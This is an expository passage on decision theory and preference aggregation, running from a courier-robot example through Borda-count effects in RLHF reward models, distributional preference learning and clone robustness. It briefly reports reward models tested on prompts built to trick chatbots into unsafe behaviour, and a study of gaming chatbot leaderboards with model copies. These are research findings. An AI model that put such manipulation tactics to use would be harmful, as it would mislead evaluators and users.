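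The maximum also requires whoever picks the detail to share the firm's goal. Suppose the firm replaces the robot with a driver paid per delivery. The driver could wait for dry weather but leaves the parcel at once, so the door is worth 2.8 to the firm even though somebody is in control. In general, if whoever picks has goal Q, a place is worth the value of R at the situation Q ranks highest. This is the maximum if Q equals R and the minimum if Q is the exact opposite of R.

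The later chooser can be the same person who chose the menu. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, study people who may be tempted by a worse option later and therefore strictly prefer a smaller menu. Scoring each menu by its best item can't represent this preference, because removing an item never raises the maximum.

### When chance settles it

If a robot has to leave the parcel on the day it arrives, whatever the weather, its best choice is the neighbour, which averages 3, compared with 2.8 for the door and 1 for the depot.

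Richard Jeffrey's decision theory uses this average as its basic measure of value. It assigns desirabilities to propositions, such as "the parcel is at the door", that may be true in many different situations. Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, writes the desirability of a proposition A as

des(A) = value(A) / prob(A)

where value(A) is the sum of utility times probability over all the situations in which A is true. If a robot goes to the door one time in three regardless of the weather, "door" has value 2.8/3 and probability 1/3, so its desirability is 2.8.

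Desirabilities of this kind have an averaging property. If A is preferred to B and the two can't both be true, "A or B" ranks between them. Bolker points out that some rankings have this property but don't come from any probabilities and utilities. A further condition, impartiality, excludes them. Even then, the probabilities are not always unique. Sometimes one can raise the probabilities of good situations, lower those of bad ones and rescale the desirabilities to compensate, without changing the ranking of any proposition. The firm may therefore be unable to work out its weights from its preferences, and needs a weather forecast to set them.

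The courier's choice is sensitive to that forecast. If the chance of dry weather is p, the door averages 16p − 6, which exceeds 3 once p is above 0.5625. The forecast of 0.55 is only 0.0125 below that threshold. The firm would need more than 6,300 days of records, or about 17 years, to detect such a small difference with a margin of two standard errors. But a mistake this close to the threshold does little harm. If the true chance is 0.55, a robot that wrongly chooses the door loses only 0.2 per parcel on average.

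### Weights that depend on behaviour

Errors can be much larger if the weights come from records of a robot that behaves differently. The robot that averages 7.3 uses the door only in dry weather and the neighbour only if the neighbour is known, so its records accurately show 10 for the door, 7 for the neighbour and 1 for the depot.

Now suppose the firm gives these three scores to a new robot that can't observe the weather or the neighbour. It takes every parcel to the door, expecting 10, and gets 2.8. If the firm corrects the door's score and leaves the neighbour's at 7, the robot switches to the neighbour, where it gets 3. After a second correction the scores are 2.8 and 3, and the robot stays with the neighbour. Both of the original scores were accurate for the first robot.

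Better abilities can also make the weights wrong. A robot with no sensors might produce scores of 2.8 for the door and 3 for the neighbour. If the firm then gives it a rain sensor and lets it wait, it can wait for dry weather before delivering to the door. The door's average rises to 10, minus a penalty for waiting, but a robot that still uses the old scores will go to the neighbour.

Leonard Savage's decision theory avoids this problem by assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes Savage's states as features of the world that the agent can't control, and each state has one probability whatever the agent does. The weather on a fixed delivery day is a state in this sense, but the weather at the moment of delivery is not if the robot can choose that moment. A designer who uses a weighted average should therefore check that the robot can't affect anything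 the weights describe, and check again whenever the robot gains a new ability.

Jeffrey's formula has no such restriction, since prob(dry and door) can reflect the robot's habits. For the robot that uses the door only in dry weather, the desirability of "door" is 5.5/0.55 = 10. This correctly measures how good it is to hear that this robot left a parcel at the door, but a robot that hasn't seen the weather can't use it to decide whether to go there.

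### The cost of committing early

A robot that sees the context before it chooses a place averages 7.3, while one that has to commit first can average at most 3. Committing early therefore costs 4.3 per parcel, and most of that comes from not knowing the weather:

| What the robot sees before choosing | Best plan | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Neighbour | 3 |
| Whether the neighbour is known | Neighbour if known, otherwise door | 4.9 |
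| The weather | Door if dry, otherwise neighbour | 6.85 |
| Both | Door if dry; in rain, neighbour if known, otherwise depot | 7.3 |

No aggregation rule can recover the difference, because with one score for each of the three places, the robot makes the same choice in every context, and no fixed choice averages more than 3. A firm whose robot can see the weather should keep the weather in the coarse setting.

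Kreps's theory covers this case as well. Suppose the firm must decide today which places to keep available tomorrow, when the robot will see the context and pick the best available place. Keeping only the door is worth 2.8, and keeping only the depot is worth 1. Keeping both is worth 0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 1 = 5.95, so adding the depot to the door more than doubles the menu's value, even though the depot is worth less on its own. This violates the condition for valuing a menu by its best item.

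Kreps calls such a taste for larger menus a preference for flexibility, and proves that a broad class of menu rankings behaves as if the chooser were uncertain about future tastes. In the finite form that Barberà and colleagues give, the value of a menu A is

sum over states s of p(s) · (maximum of u(x, s) over all x in A)

For the courier, the states are the four contexts and u is the table. A complete and transitive ranking of menus has this form if and only if it meets two conditions. First, a menu must be at least as good as any part of it. Second, if adding B to A makes no difference, adding B to a larger menu that includes A must make no difference either.

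The probabilities in this formula are not unique. If we halve the probability of dry weather and double every value in the dry columns, the products stay the same. Rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1 then changes no ranking. Kreps's states aren't unique either, but Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, obtain uniqueness results by giving the agent a richer set of options. They also allow the agent to prefer commitment in some contingencies.

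### When an opponent settles it, or nobody knows

If a rival can arrange the worst context after seeing where the robot goes, the places are worth −6, −1 and 1, and the robot should choose the depot. This is the *maximin* rule, which picks the option with the best worst case. People also use it when there is no rival but they have no idea of the odds.

Taking the minimum is right only if the opponent moves second. Suppose the opponent can cause rain or send a stranger to the neighbour's house, but not both, and must decide before it knows where the robot is going. The worst cases are unchanged, so maximin still picks the depot, for a value of 1. But the robot can guarantee a higher average by choosing at random, going to the door with probability 1/3 and to the neighbour with probability 2/3. It then averages (−6 + 2 × 7)/3 = 2.67 if the opponent causes rain and (10 − 2 × 1)/3 = 2.67 if the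 opponent sends a stranger.

Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, describe a central objection to maximin, that it focuses on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low they are. For the courier, the rule also gives rain the same influence whether it falls one day in two or one day in a thousand. The worst case also depends on how many remote possibilities the firm lists. If the firm adds a context where the depot burns down and the parcel scores −50, the depot's minimum falls from 1 to −50 and the robot goes to the neighbour. Listing rare disasters for the neighbour and the door as well would change the decision again. Puppe and Schlag nevertheless show that a set of axioms John Milnor proposed in 1954 still singles out maximin when different states have different possible outcomes, as long as the achievable payoffs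 overlap across states.

An agent with partial knowledge of the odds can compare options by their lowest possible average instead of their worst outcome. Suppose the firm knows each of its two probabilities only to within w. The lowest possible averages are then 2.8 − 16w for the door and 3 − 8w for the neighbour, while the depot stays at 1. With w = 0.1, these averages are 1.2 for the door and 2.2 for the neighbour, so the neighbour is still best. The depot becomes best once w exceeds 0.25.

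*Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Givan, Leach and Dean, 1997) applies this idea to sequential tasks. Its model gives an interval for every reward and transition probability, and so describes a family of ordinary decision processes. It can represent merged states, as in the interval model that Schmidt and colleagues compared with averaging. A companion paper, *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (Dean, Givan and Leach, 1997), extracts two models from this family. The pessimistic model has the lowest optimal value at every state at once, and the optimistic model has the highest. The true optimal value lies between the two. An agent that follows the best policy for the pessimistic model will do at least as well in the original process as that model predicts.

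The guarantee can be very conservative when each detail is settled independently by chance, because the pessimistic model allows the worst case at every step. If the robot takes 100 parcels to the neighbour on 100 independent days, the interval for the total runs from −100 to 700. The expected total is 300, with a standard deviation of 40, so the lower bound is ten standard deviations below the expected total. The bound would be exact against an opponent that acts every day.

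### Between the extremes

In 1951, Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that scores an option by α times its best value plus (1 − α) times its worst, where α is a degree of optimism between 0 and 1. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains that he meant it for situations where the evidence is too sparse to assign probabilities. The courier's scores are 16α − 6 for the door, 8α − 1 for the neighbour and 1 for the depot. The depot is best when α is below 0.25, the neighbour when it is between 0.25 and 0.625, and the door when it is higher.

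Hurwicz's rule ignores everything between the best and worst values, and it ignores the odds even when they are known. A family that uses the odds is the *entropic* score:

(1/β) · log E[exp(β·R)]

Here E is the average over a fibre and β is any number except 0. The formula replaces each value R with exp(βR), averages the results, and converts the average back to the original scale. A positive β gives more weight to high values and raises the score above the average, while a negative β does the opposite. For the door at β = 0.1, the average of the exponentials is 0.55 × 2.718 + 0.45 × 0.549 = 1.742, so the score is log(1.742)/0.1 = 5.55.

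| β | Door | Neighbour | Depot | Best place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ (minimum) | −6 | −1 | 1 | Depot |
| −1 | −5.20 | −0.31 | 1 | Depot |
| −0.1 | −0.22 | 2.22 | 1 | Neighbour |
| 0 (average) | 2.8 | 3 | 1 | Neighbour |
| 0.1 | 5.55 | 3.78 | 1 | Door |
| 1 | 9.40 | 6.31 | 1 | Door |
| ∞ (maximum) | 10 | 7 | 1 | Door |

The rows for 0 and ±∞ are limits. The score approaches the maximum M as β grows. If w is the weight on the situations with value M, the average of exp(βR) is between w·exp(βM) and exp(βM), so the score is between M + log(w)/β and M. For the door, log(0.55) is −0.60, so the score is at least 9.40 at β = 1. The argument for the minimum is the same with the signs reversed.

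For β close to 0, the score is approximately the average plus β/2 times the variance. The variance is 63.36 for the door and 16 for the neighbour, so a slight preference for variation changes the decision from the neighbour to the door, at β ≈ 0.0085. For negative β, the depot doesn't overtake the neighbour until β falls to about −0.3.

The entropic score also fits the question of who settles the detail. Let p be the forecast, and suppose the robot can replace it with any other distribution q over the contexts, at a price of 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, the measure that de Blanc used to compare predictions. Let q\* be the distribution that weights each situation in proportion to p·exp(βR). For β > 0, substituting q\* into the definition of the divergence gives

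E_q[R] − (1/β)·KL(q, p) = (1/β)·log E_p[exp(βR)] − (1/β)·KL(q, q\*)

The last divergence is never negative and is 0 when q = q\*, so the entropic score is the most the robot can achieve after subtracting a penalty for its influence. At β = 0.1, the robot raises the chance of dry weather at the door from 0.55 to 0.86. This lifts the average to 7.73, and subtracting the penalty of 2.18 leaves 5.55. If β is negative, an opponent chooses q and the penalty applies to the opponent, so it is added to the robot's score. At β = −0.1, the opponent lowers the chance of dry weather to 0.20, and the door's average drops to −2.83. Adding the penalty of 2.61 brings the score to −0.22.

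As β goes from −∞ to ∞, control of the detail passes from an all-powerful opponent to a weak one, then to chance, and then increasingly to the robot. But a designer still has to set β, and its meaning depends on the goal's units. If the firm multiplies all its values by 10, it has to divide β by 10 to keep the same ranking.

Large values of β also make the score very sensitive to rare events. Adding a one in a thousand chance of a windfall worth 100 to the door raises its average by only 0.1, but at β = 0.1 its entropic score rises from 5.55 to 31.7. That increase is absurd unless the robot can make the windfall more likely on the stated terms, in which case it is reasonable.

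### When only a ranking is available

Averages and entropic scores need numbers. If the firm can only rank the fine situations, it could look for a rule that turns this ranking directly into a ranking of sets. Kannai and Peleg (1984), in *A note on the extension of an order on a set to the power set*, prove that no such rule can satisfy two reasonable conditions at once.

They start with a ranking of objects that has no ties, and they want a ranking of all nonempty sets of those objects. It should be complete, so that it compares any two sets, and transitive. The two conditions are:

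- *Dominance.* Adding an object that is better than everything in a finite set makes the set strictly better. Adding one that is worse than everything in it makes the set strictly worse.
- *Independence.* If B is strictly better than C, and an object a belongs to neither, then B with a added is at least as good as C with a added.

If there are at least six objects, no complete and transitive ranking of the sets satisfies both.

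Suppose six of the objects are numbered from 1 (worst) to 6 (best), with the numbers showing only their order. Kannai and Peleg first show that every set is exactly as good as the pair formed by its worst and best members. For {1, 2, 3, 4}, the proof starts from dominance, by which {4} is better than {4, 3}, which is better than {4, 3, 2}. By independence, adding 1 to both {4} and {4, 3, 2} shows that {1, 4} is at least as good as {1, 2, 3, 4}. Similarly, {1, 2, 3} is better than {1}, and adding 4 to both shows that {1, 2, 3, 4} is at least as good as {1, 4}. The two sets are therefore equally good.

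The contradiction comes from comparing {4} with {2, 5}:

1. Suppose {4} is better. Adding 1 to both makes {1, 4} at least as good as {1, 2, 5}. Filling in the middle members, which changes nothing, makes {1, 2, 3, 4} at least as good as {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. But dominance requires the second set to be better, because it adds 5 to the first.
2. So {2, 5} must be at least as good as {4}, since the ranking is complete. It is then strictly better than {3}. Adding 6 to both makes {2, 5, 6} at least as good as {3, 6}, and filling in the middle makes {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} at least as good as {3, 4, 5, 6}. But dominance requires the first set to be worse, because it adds 2 to the second.

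Six is the smallest number for which this holds. Barberà and colleagues note that suitable rankings exist for up to five objects. The courier's table has five different values: 10, 7, 1, −1 and −6. If the firm decided that a dry but windy day at the door was worth 9, the table would have six.

Ranking sets by their maximum satisfies independence, because adding the same object to two sets can't reverse the order of their maxima. It violates the second half of dominance, since {5} and {2, 5} tie. Ranking by the minimum also satisfies independence but violates the first half of dominance, since {2} and {2, 5} tie.

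Whether this is a defect depends on how an object is chosen from the set. If the robot chooses, it can ignore an extra bad option, so the second half of dominance is wrong. If an opponent chooses, they can ignore an extra good option, so the first half is wrong. Both halves are compelling only when the choice is random, and then independence is doubtful. Suppose the objects are worth 1 to 6 and every member of a set is equally likely. {4} averages 4 and {2, 5} averages 3.5. Adding the object worth 1 to both sets lowers the averages to 2.5 and 2.67, which reverses the order, because the new object takes half the probability in the first set but only a third in the second.

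Breaking ties can restore dominance. One such rule compares the worst members and, if they tie, the best. It satisfies dominance, so by the theorem it can't satisfy independence for six or more objects. For example, it ranks {4} above {3, 6}, but after adding 1 to both, it ranks {1, 3, 6} above {1, 4}. Barberà and colleagues nevertheless report a theorem by Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu which implies that this rule satisfies independence. Arlegi (2003), in *A note on Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu's "Choice under complete uncertainty"*, shows that two of the rules in that work fail one of the axioms used to characterise them, and offers a repaired version. *Leximin*, which compares the worst members, then the second worst, and so on, also satisfies dominance and fails independence. It ranks {3, 4} above {3}, because a set with members left over wins, but after adding 5 to both, it ranks {3, 5} above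 {3, 4, 5}.

Kannai and Peleg point out that both conditions can be kept if the ranking is allowed to be incomplete. In one such ranking, A is at least as good as B when A's worst member is at least as good as B's worst and A's best member is at least as good as B's best. This rule can't compare any two of the courier's places, because the door has the best maximum and the worst minimum, the depot has the reverse, and the neighbour is between them on both.

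The theorem applies to rules that must rank every set. *Ranking Sets of Objects: The Complexity of Avoiding Impossibility Results* notes that the conditions can be compatible when only some sets need ranking. A single task map requires a ranking only of its fibres, and no two fibres share a member. Dominance applies to a set and an enlarged version of itself, and independence restricts the ranking of two sets that share an object, so neither condition restricts how the firm ranks the door, the neighbour and the depot. The conflict arises when the firm wants one rule that will still give sensible rankings after the firm redraws the map or adds new situations to a fibre.

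## Aggregation by voting in preference learning

The courier firm knows that it has to pick an aggregation rule, but chatbot developers often push a goal forward without picking one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and use the choices to fit a *reward model*, a function that gives each answer a score. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. People's choices can depend on facts that are not among the reward model's inputs, such as who is choosing. The comparisons therefore come from a goal defined on pairs of an answer and a context, while the reward model scores answers alone.

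Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information *hidden context*. They prove that the standard fitting method combines the contexts using a voting rule called the *Borda count*. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that this happens even when designers intend to take no position on how to combine preferences.

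### Fitting one number to many contexts

Write u(a, z) for the value of answer a in context z. The fine setting contains the pairs (a, z), the coarse setting contains the answers, and the task map drops z. The context might be the person's identity, the instructions they received, something only they can observe, or a passing error of judgement. Each comparison takes place within one context, so the data contain only how often one answer beats another:

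p(a, b) = probability, over contexts z, that u(a, z) > u(b, z)

A tie counts as half a win.

The usual way to turn these frequencies into rewards is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It assumes that people prefer a to b with probability

exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t))

Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The developer chooses the rewards that make the observed choices most likely, with a small penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared rewards to keep them finite.

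The Borda count of an answer is its average chance of beating an answer drawn at random from all n answers, itself included:

BC(a) = (1/n) · sum over c of p(a, c), with p(a, a) = ½

In an election, this amounts to giving a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower.

The proof that the fitted rewards rank answers by Borda count assumes that the developer has the true frequency for every pair, weights all pairs equally, and can set each answer's reward freely.

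1. At the best fit, the derivative with respect to each r(a) is zero. This gives λ·r(a) + sum over c ≠ a of [σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(a, c)] = 0.
2. Including a itself in the sum changes nothing, since σ(0) and p(a, a) are both ½. Rearranging gives n·BC(a) = λ·r(a) + sum over c of σ(r(a) − r(c)).
3. Define G(t) = λt + sum over c of σ(t − r(c)). This is the same function for every answer, and it is strictly increasing. Since n·BC(a) = G(r(a)), one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

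The argument doesn't assume that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that restates the theorem, traces the identity in step 2 to Ernst Zermelo in 1929, though Zermelo did assume the model.

### The courier's parcels, two places at a time

Suppose the firm has lost its table and asks customers for comparisons instead. Each customer knows the weather and the neighbour on a given day and says which of two places would be better, but the firm records only the answer.

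| Place | Beats door | Beats neighbour | Beats depot | Borda count | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.533 | 2.8 |
| Neighbour | 0.45 | – | 0.50 | 0.483 | 3 |
| Depot | 0.45 | 0.50 | – | 0.483 | 1 |

The door is preferred to both other options whenever it is dry, so it has the highest Borda count, although the neighbour has the highest average. Without the penalty, the fitted reward for the door is log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 higher than the rewards for the other two, which are equal. These rewards reproduce all three frequencies exactly, so the firm would find nothing wrong by checking the fit.

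Training can magnify a small gap in reward. The standard setup penalises a chatbot for drifting from its original behaviour. Under this setup, ideal training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(k·r), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. Here r is the answer's reward, and k is larger when the developer sets a weaker penalty. If the three places start out equally likely, k = 10 raises the door's probability to 79%.

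Siththaranjan and colleagues give another formula for the Borda count that explains why it disagrees with the average. They replace each value with its percentile among the answers in the same context, then average the percentiles over contexts. With three places and no ties, the best gets 5/6, the middle one 1/2 and the worst 1/6. The door is best in dry weather and worst in the rain, so its Borda count is 0.55 × 5/6 + 0.45 × 1/6 = 0.533. If a wet parcel at the door were worth −600 instead of −6, the door would still be worst in the rain, so its Borda count would stay the same, but its average would fall to −264.5.

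Because it uses percentiles, Borda also differs from the maximum, the minimum and the average, which compute the door's score from the door's own row. The door's Borda count depends on the values of the neighbour and the depot, and on which other places are on the list.

### When Borda and the average agree

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the two rules to rank answers alike. An answer's *residual* is its value in a random context minus its average. If the residuals of all answers are independent and have the same distribution, and the difference between two residuals is close enough to zero often enough, a higher average means a higher Borda count. This is because, of any two answers, the one with the higher average then has at least as good a chance against any third answer and wins more than half of the direct comparisons between the two. Uniform and normal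 residuals both satisfy the requirement about small differences.

The courier's residuals are independent, since the weather affects only the door's residual and the neighbour's identity affects only the neighbour's. But their distributions differ. The door's residual is 7.2 or −8.8, the neighbour's is 4 or −4, and the depot's is always 0.

In many applications the residuals are not independent, because one fact about a person affects several answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks customers whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant and the other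 20% gain 20. Mentioning it then raises average utility by 3.2, but four out of five comparisons favour leaving it out.

It is tempting to conclude that Borda goes wrong only when the majority is on the wrong side. A second example of theirs rules this out:

| Option | Value | Average | Beats a | Beats b | Beats c | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 6 | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.567 |
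| b | 3 with probability 0.9, otherwise 1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | – | 0.9 | 0.600 |
| c | always 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | – | 0.333 |

In every pair, most comparisons favour the option with the higher average. Option a beats both of the others and is worth more than twice as much as b, but b has the highest Borda count because it beats c so reliably. Without c, a would come first.

### What comparisons leave out

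A better method of fitting can't solve the problem in general. Suppose option a is always worth 0, and option b is worth 3 in half of all contexts and −1 in the other half. Then b has an average value of 1 and wins half of the comparisons. If b were instead worth 1 in half of the contexts and −3 in the other half, its average would be −1, but it would still win half. The data are identical, so any deterministic method gives the same ranking in both cases and is wrong in at least one. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that comparisons with hidden context cannot always identify the ranking by average value, however many comparisons there are.

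If a single annotator chooses as the Bradley–Terry model describes, their mistakes supply the missing information. They make more mistakes when the gap between two rewards is small, so the frequency of their choices reveals the gap. But Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that when the choices of two such annotators are pooled, any method's estimate of their mean rewards can be off by an arbitrarily large amount.

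The link between mistakes and importance is also doubtful for a single person. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) points out that people almost always choose a correctly spelled answer over a misspelled one, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large.

Numerical scores do identify the average. If people report u(a, z) itself and the developer fits the rewards by minimising squared error, each answer's reward is its average score over the contexts in the data. If customers reported the values in the courier's table, the firm would therefore choose the neighbour.

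The difficulty is getting people to use the same scale. Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. The labellers said each judgement took about 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. In one test, they compared whole models that differed on only three prompts. Training on these amounts selected the model they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on comparisons alone.

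In a test with ordinary chatbot training, the two methods produced the preferred answer about equally often, at 51.6% and 51.1%. When the researchers weighted each case by the stated payment, training on payments led 56.7% to 52.8%. It did worse on style, which suggests that it gave up small improvements for larger ones.

No money changed hands in these experiments, and Whitfill and Slocum aim to recover a single developer's preferences. With many users, someone still has to decide how one person's dollar compares with another's. Money would be an especially awkward scale for the college chatbot, because the students who most need aid can afford to pay the least for information about it. Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's figures by their standard deviation, which reduces this problem by assuming that everyone's preferences are equally strong overall.

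### Training on helpfulness and harmlessness together

Developers who have only comparisons can still look for signs of hidden context. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' *distributional preference learning*, the reward model gives each answer a probability distribution over values instead of a single number. One version uses a normal distribution with mean μ(a) and variance s²(a), and predicts that a beats b with probability

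Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s²(a) + s²(b)))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The other version, called categorical, puts probabilities on a fixed set of evenly spaced values.

The first test of the method used made-up options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 is worth its number, while an option of 0.8 or more is worth either twice its number or nothing, with equal probability. Each option's average value therefore equals its number, and the best option is 1. But the Borda count rises to 0.9 for options just below 0.8, then drops to 0.45. The standard reward model closely followed the Borda count, while the distributional models correctly gave high variance to the options above 0.8.

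The main experiment used a public dataset in which people had compared two chatbot replies, judging some pairs by helpfulness and honesty and others by harmlessness. When a developer pools the two parts, the judge's standard becomes hidden context. In the original data, the reward models could still predict the standard from the user's request, because the harmlessness part consisted mostly of requests meant to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had another language model, GPT-3.5, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard, which made the standard harder to predict from the request.

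They then tested each reward model on 187 pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to requests designed to trick a chatbot into unsafe behaviour. They also measured how often each model agreed with people about which reply to an ordinary request was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
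| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

A reward model trained only on harmlessness nearly always preferred the safe reply, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. Training on both restored most of its ability to judge helpfulness, but the model then preferred the harmful reply in a quarter of the pairs.

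The distributional models did slightly worse than the standard one when the researchers ranked replies by their means. The improvement came from risk aversion, which meant scoring each reply by the value it has only a 1% chance of falling below. This is close to taking the minimum over contexts. A reply that is helpful but harmful rates well on one standard and badly on the other, so its distribution is wide and its risk-averse score is low. The standard model preferred the harmful reply in 47 pairs, and the risk-averse models did so in 38 and 25. The drop from 47 to 38 is modest for a test of this size.

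The researchers also computed r², the share of the variation in value that comes from differences between answers rather than from hidden context. For the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 on helpfulness data, 0.77 on harmlessness data and 0.53 on the combined data. For the categorical model, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The values depend on the type of model, but both types had their lowest r² on the combined data, which did not indicate which standard applied to each pair.

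Distributional learning uses the same comparisons as ordinary fitting, so it has the same limit, and its distributions depend partly on the shape the designer assumes. If the mean-and-variance version were fitted to the courier's comparisons, it would still give the door the highest mean, because with normal distributions the more frequent winner always has the higher mean. Because the neighbour and the depot tie with each other and do equally well against the door, it would also give them the same variance, even though the depot's value never changes. Scores by context would show this difference.

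### Near-duplicate answers

An answer's Borda count depends on the list of alternatives, so it can change when somebody adds a copy of an answer already on the list. In the example with options a, b and c, b comes first with a count of 0.6. Adding two more copies of b puts a first, by 0.58 to 0.56, because a usually beats b and is now compared with it more often. Halpern and colleagues explain that chatbot answers are especially prone to this because a language model tends to produce many paraphrases of a few basic answers. The number of paraphrases in the data has little to do with what people want.

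Procaccia and colleagues call a method of fitting rewards robust if adding an answer close enough to an existing one changes the fitted rewards by an arbitrarily small amount and gives the two answers nearly the same reward. They prove that the standard Bradley–Terry fit is not robust. In their example, a language model wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of reader, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions that focused on romance had the highest average reward at first, but those that focused on art ranked highest after the researchers added near-copies to the data.

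Their remedy is to weight each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Near-copies then divide one weight between them. For example, three answers at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a square have weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a new answer is added at (0.9, 1), it gets 0.395, the weight of the answer at (1, 1) drops to 0.025, and the other two lose less than 0.04 each. The weighted fit is provably robust, and its rewards hardly changed in the Paris test.

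Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only for the way the designer chooses to represent answers as points and measure the distance between them. A poor choice might treat two medical answers as close even though a single "not" reverses the meaning.

The same sensitivity affects public leaderboards that rank chatbots by people's votes. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that adding copies of other models can raise a chatbot by up to 15 places.

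### The case for Borda and the case against

Halpern and colleagues say that Borda rewards breadth of acceptability. An answer does well if it beats many alternatives in many contexts, so an answer that most people find decent can defeat one that a narrow majority loves and everybody else hates. This is a reasonable aim for a chatbot that must serve everyone with one set of rewards. Critics reply that Borda favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

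Borda also limits how much any one context can contribute, because no answer can do better than first or worse than last. This hurt the low-income students in the college example. But Siththaranjan and colleagues observe that catering to whichever group has the most extreme preferences, as an average does, could be dangerous. People can't gain influence over a Borda ranking by exaggerating how strongly they feel, though they can sometimes gain it by misreporting which answer they prefer.

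If everyone prefers a to b, a has the higher Borda count. Lin and Brown (2026) use this in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* to show that when people with different aims all put safety first, the fitted reward ranks every safe course of action above every unsafe one. According to Halpern and colleagues, the guarantee can fail when the reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features, because the developer can no longer adjust each answer's reward separately. Lin and Brown also prove that a group supplying a large enough share of the comparisons determines the whole ranking. With three options, any share above two thirds is enough.

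Borda doesn't always choose the compromise, however. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) consider a model that can't tell three kinds of question apart and must use one strategy for all of them, so the kind of question acts as hidden context. These values fit their example:

| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total value | Borda points |
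|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

C has the highest total and is never worse than second, but Borda chooses A. Borda gives a strategy a point for each rival it beats on each question, so the result again depends on which strategies are on the list. If we add two mediocre strategies that always rank just below C, C wins with 9 points to A's 8.

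Zhao and colleagues suggest that careful reasoning, in which a model goes back to check its steps, is a strategy like C. It helps across many problems but looks long-winded on any problem where the first attempt was right. For each of 50 questions, they generated two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. A language model acting as the annotator preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases.

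They also prove that for any method that learns from comparisons alone, there are goals for which the best achievable average value exceeds the method's by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, provided there are many more possible questions than strategies. A result they take from voting theory shows that a few numerical scores can keep this factor bounded, and the number of scores needed grows only as the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies.

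Developers can also apply other voting rules to the same comparisons. The *Copeland rule* ranks answers by how many rivals they beat head to head. A developer gets this ranking by replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. A *maximal lottery* is a probability distribution over answers that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every other distribution. Both rules choose option a, as the average does, in the example where Borda chose b. For the courier, both choose the door, which beats each rival by 55% to 45%, and they would still choose it if a wet parcel were worth −600.

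## Which direction goal specification by example needs

Chatbot developers usually collect comparisons between answers of the same kind that their reward model will later score. Robot designers often have to use examples from a different setting, such as a video of a person's hands, a simulation, or a robot with a different body. The designers know a goal R on this *example setting* E, and they want a goal on a *target setting* T, where their robot will act. Whether they need an aggregation rule depends on how the two settings are linked.

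### Four ways to link two settings

Suppose the courier firm has records of a human courier's deliveries, scored by customers. Handing over a parcel scores 10, placing it on the doormat scores 6 and dropping it on the doormat scores 2. The firm wants to score a robot that carries parcels in a drawer. The robot's deliveries can end in four situations: the customer takes the parcel from the drawer, or the parcel lies on the doormat by day, on the doormat by night, or in the hedge.

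With a *map from target to example*, f, the firm decides which human delivery each of the robot's situations counts as:

robot's situation → human delivery → score

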